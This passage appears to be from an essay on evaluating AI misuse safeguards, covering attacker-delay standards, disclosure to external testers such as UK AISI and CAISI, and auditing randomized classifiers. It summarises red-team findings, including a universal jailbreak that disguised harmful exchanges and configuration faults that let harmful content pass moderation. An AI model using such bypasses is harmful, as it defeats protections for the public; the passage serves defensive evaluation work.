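Nasr and colleagues take the stricter view. They assume that the attacker knows the design, and they argue that a defence shouldn't count as truly secure if a cluster of ordinary processors can break it in 24 hours. This standard makes practical sense because secrets leak without warning, and a delay measured on one group of testers may not hold for a cleverer attacker.

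The opposing view is that delay prevents some harm even if every defence eventually fails. UK AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* describes the aim of testing as estimating how much safeguards slow down bad actors. Many people who would misuse a model have limited skill and patience. A developer who ignored delay could not distinguish a system that can be broken in ten minutes from one that takes three months to break.

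Reports of how long an attack took need context. According to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), UK AISI's testers got hacking tips from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT in about six hours. What takes a specialist team six hours might take a novice weeks, or a few minutes if the team published its method.

The two views conflict less than they seem to, because measured delay doesn't have to depend on secrecy. Clymer and colleagues give credit for delay, but they also require testers to have at least as much information about the safeguards as attackers will have. Any delay that remains after full disclosure, including delay from a random draw, meets that requirement. The extra 15 days that would disappear after a leak are doubtful.

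A reasonable rule is that the system must meet its safety limit even if attackers know its full design, with secrecy counted only as extra margin. A developer whose system fails this test might still deploy it to a small group of verified customers, where a leak is less likely to reach an attacker with access. The developer should assume that secrecy adds no protection against a well-funded group, since such a group can pay for information or for a longer search.

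### What outside evaluators need to see

A developer that designs, tests and judges its own safeguards has an interest in a favorable result. Outsiders can check the work only if they see details that the public doesn't. In September 2025, two companies described how they had given such details to UK AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) says the company gave the testers its safeguard architecture, a record of known vulnerabilities, live classifier scores and versions of the system that ranged from unprotected to fully protected. The testers found a universal jailbreak that disguised harmful exchanges, and Anthropic restructured the safeguards because a patch would have stopped only that attack.

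OpenAI gave UK AISI prototypes of its safeguards, its internal rules on biological misuse and the written reasoning of the models that monitor conversations. It also disabled account bans, and switched off individual protections so that the testers could examine the others. OpenAI points out that real attackers have none of these advantages. The testers reported more than a dozen vulnerabilities, including faults in the product's configuration that let harmful content pass without triggering moderation. A test of the classifiers alone would have missed those faults. UK AISI confirmed that both companies had provided non-public tools and details of their safeguards.

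If a system randomizes or rotates its classifiers, testers also need a way to fix which classifier is used, a log of which one judged each attempt, and access to any held in reserve. They usually don't need copies of the weights, since the developer can let them run tests on its own computers.

An auditor checks evidence instead of attacking the system, and so can work with less information than the testers. The auditor needs the test plans, the full results, including failures, and proof that the testers attacked the version that customers use. The auditor can also check a random draw of classifiers while knowing only a label for each. If four classifiers are equally likely to be drawn, each should judge about 2,500 out of 10,000 requests, and a count outside roughly 2,410 to 2,590 would deserve an explanation.

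Each additional person who knows the design makes a leak more likely. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) lists seven security risks of giving access to evaluators from outside government, including stolen credentials, accidental exposure and access that continues after the work ends. Its remedies include giving people only the access their task requires and setting an end date for it. Google supported the project, which drew on workshops with evaluators, AI companies and security specialists.

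UK AISI's principles allow a developer to withhold sensitive details from some of the parties and to publish a redacted version of the safety case. The public version could state the measured delay, who measured it, when the claim expires and what the developer assumes attackers don't know, without revealing the secret. Readers would still have to trust the evaluators, so it helps if the developer doesn't choose which of their conclusions to publish.

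These arrangements are voluntary. In September 2026, ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* cited a Financial Times report that Anthropic had declined to give UK AISI the model before release, although similar American organisations received it. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* noted that UK AISI could still find problems in a later review, but too late for Anthropic to change the safeguards before launch. A safety case that relies on outside testing should list the organisations that tested this version and what each of them saw, because an evaluator's work on an earlier model is no evidence about a new one.
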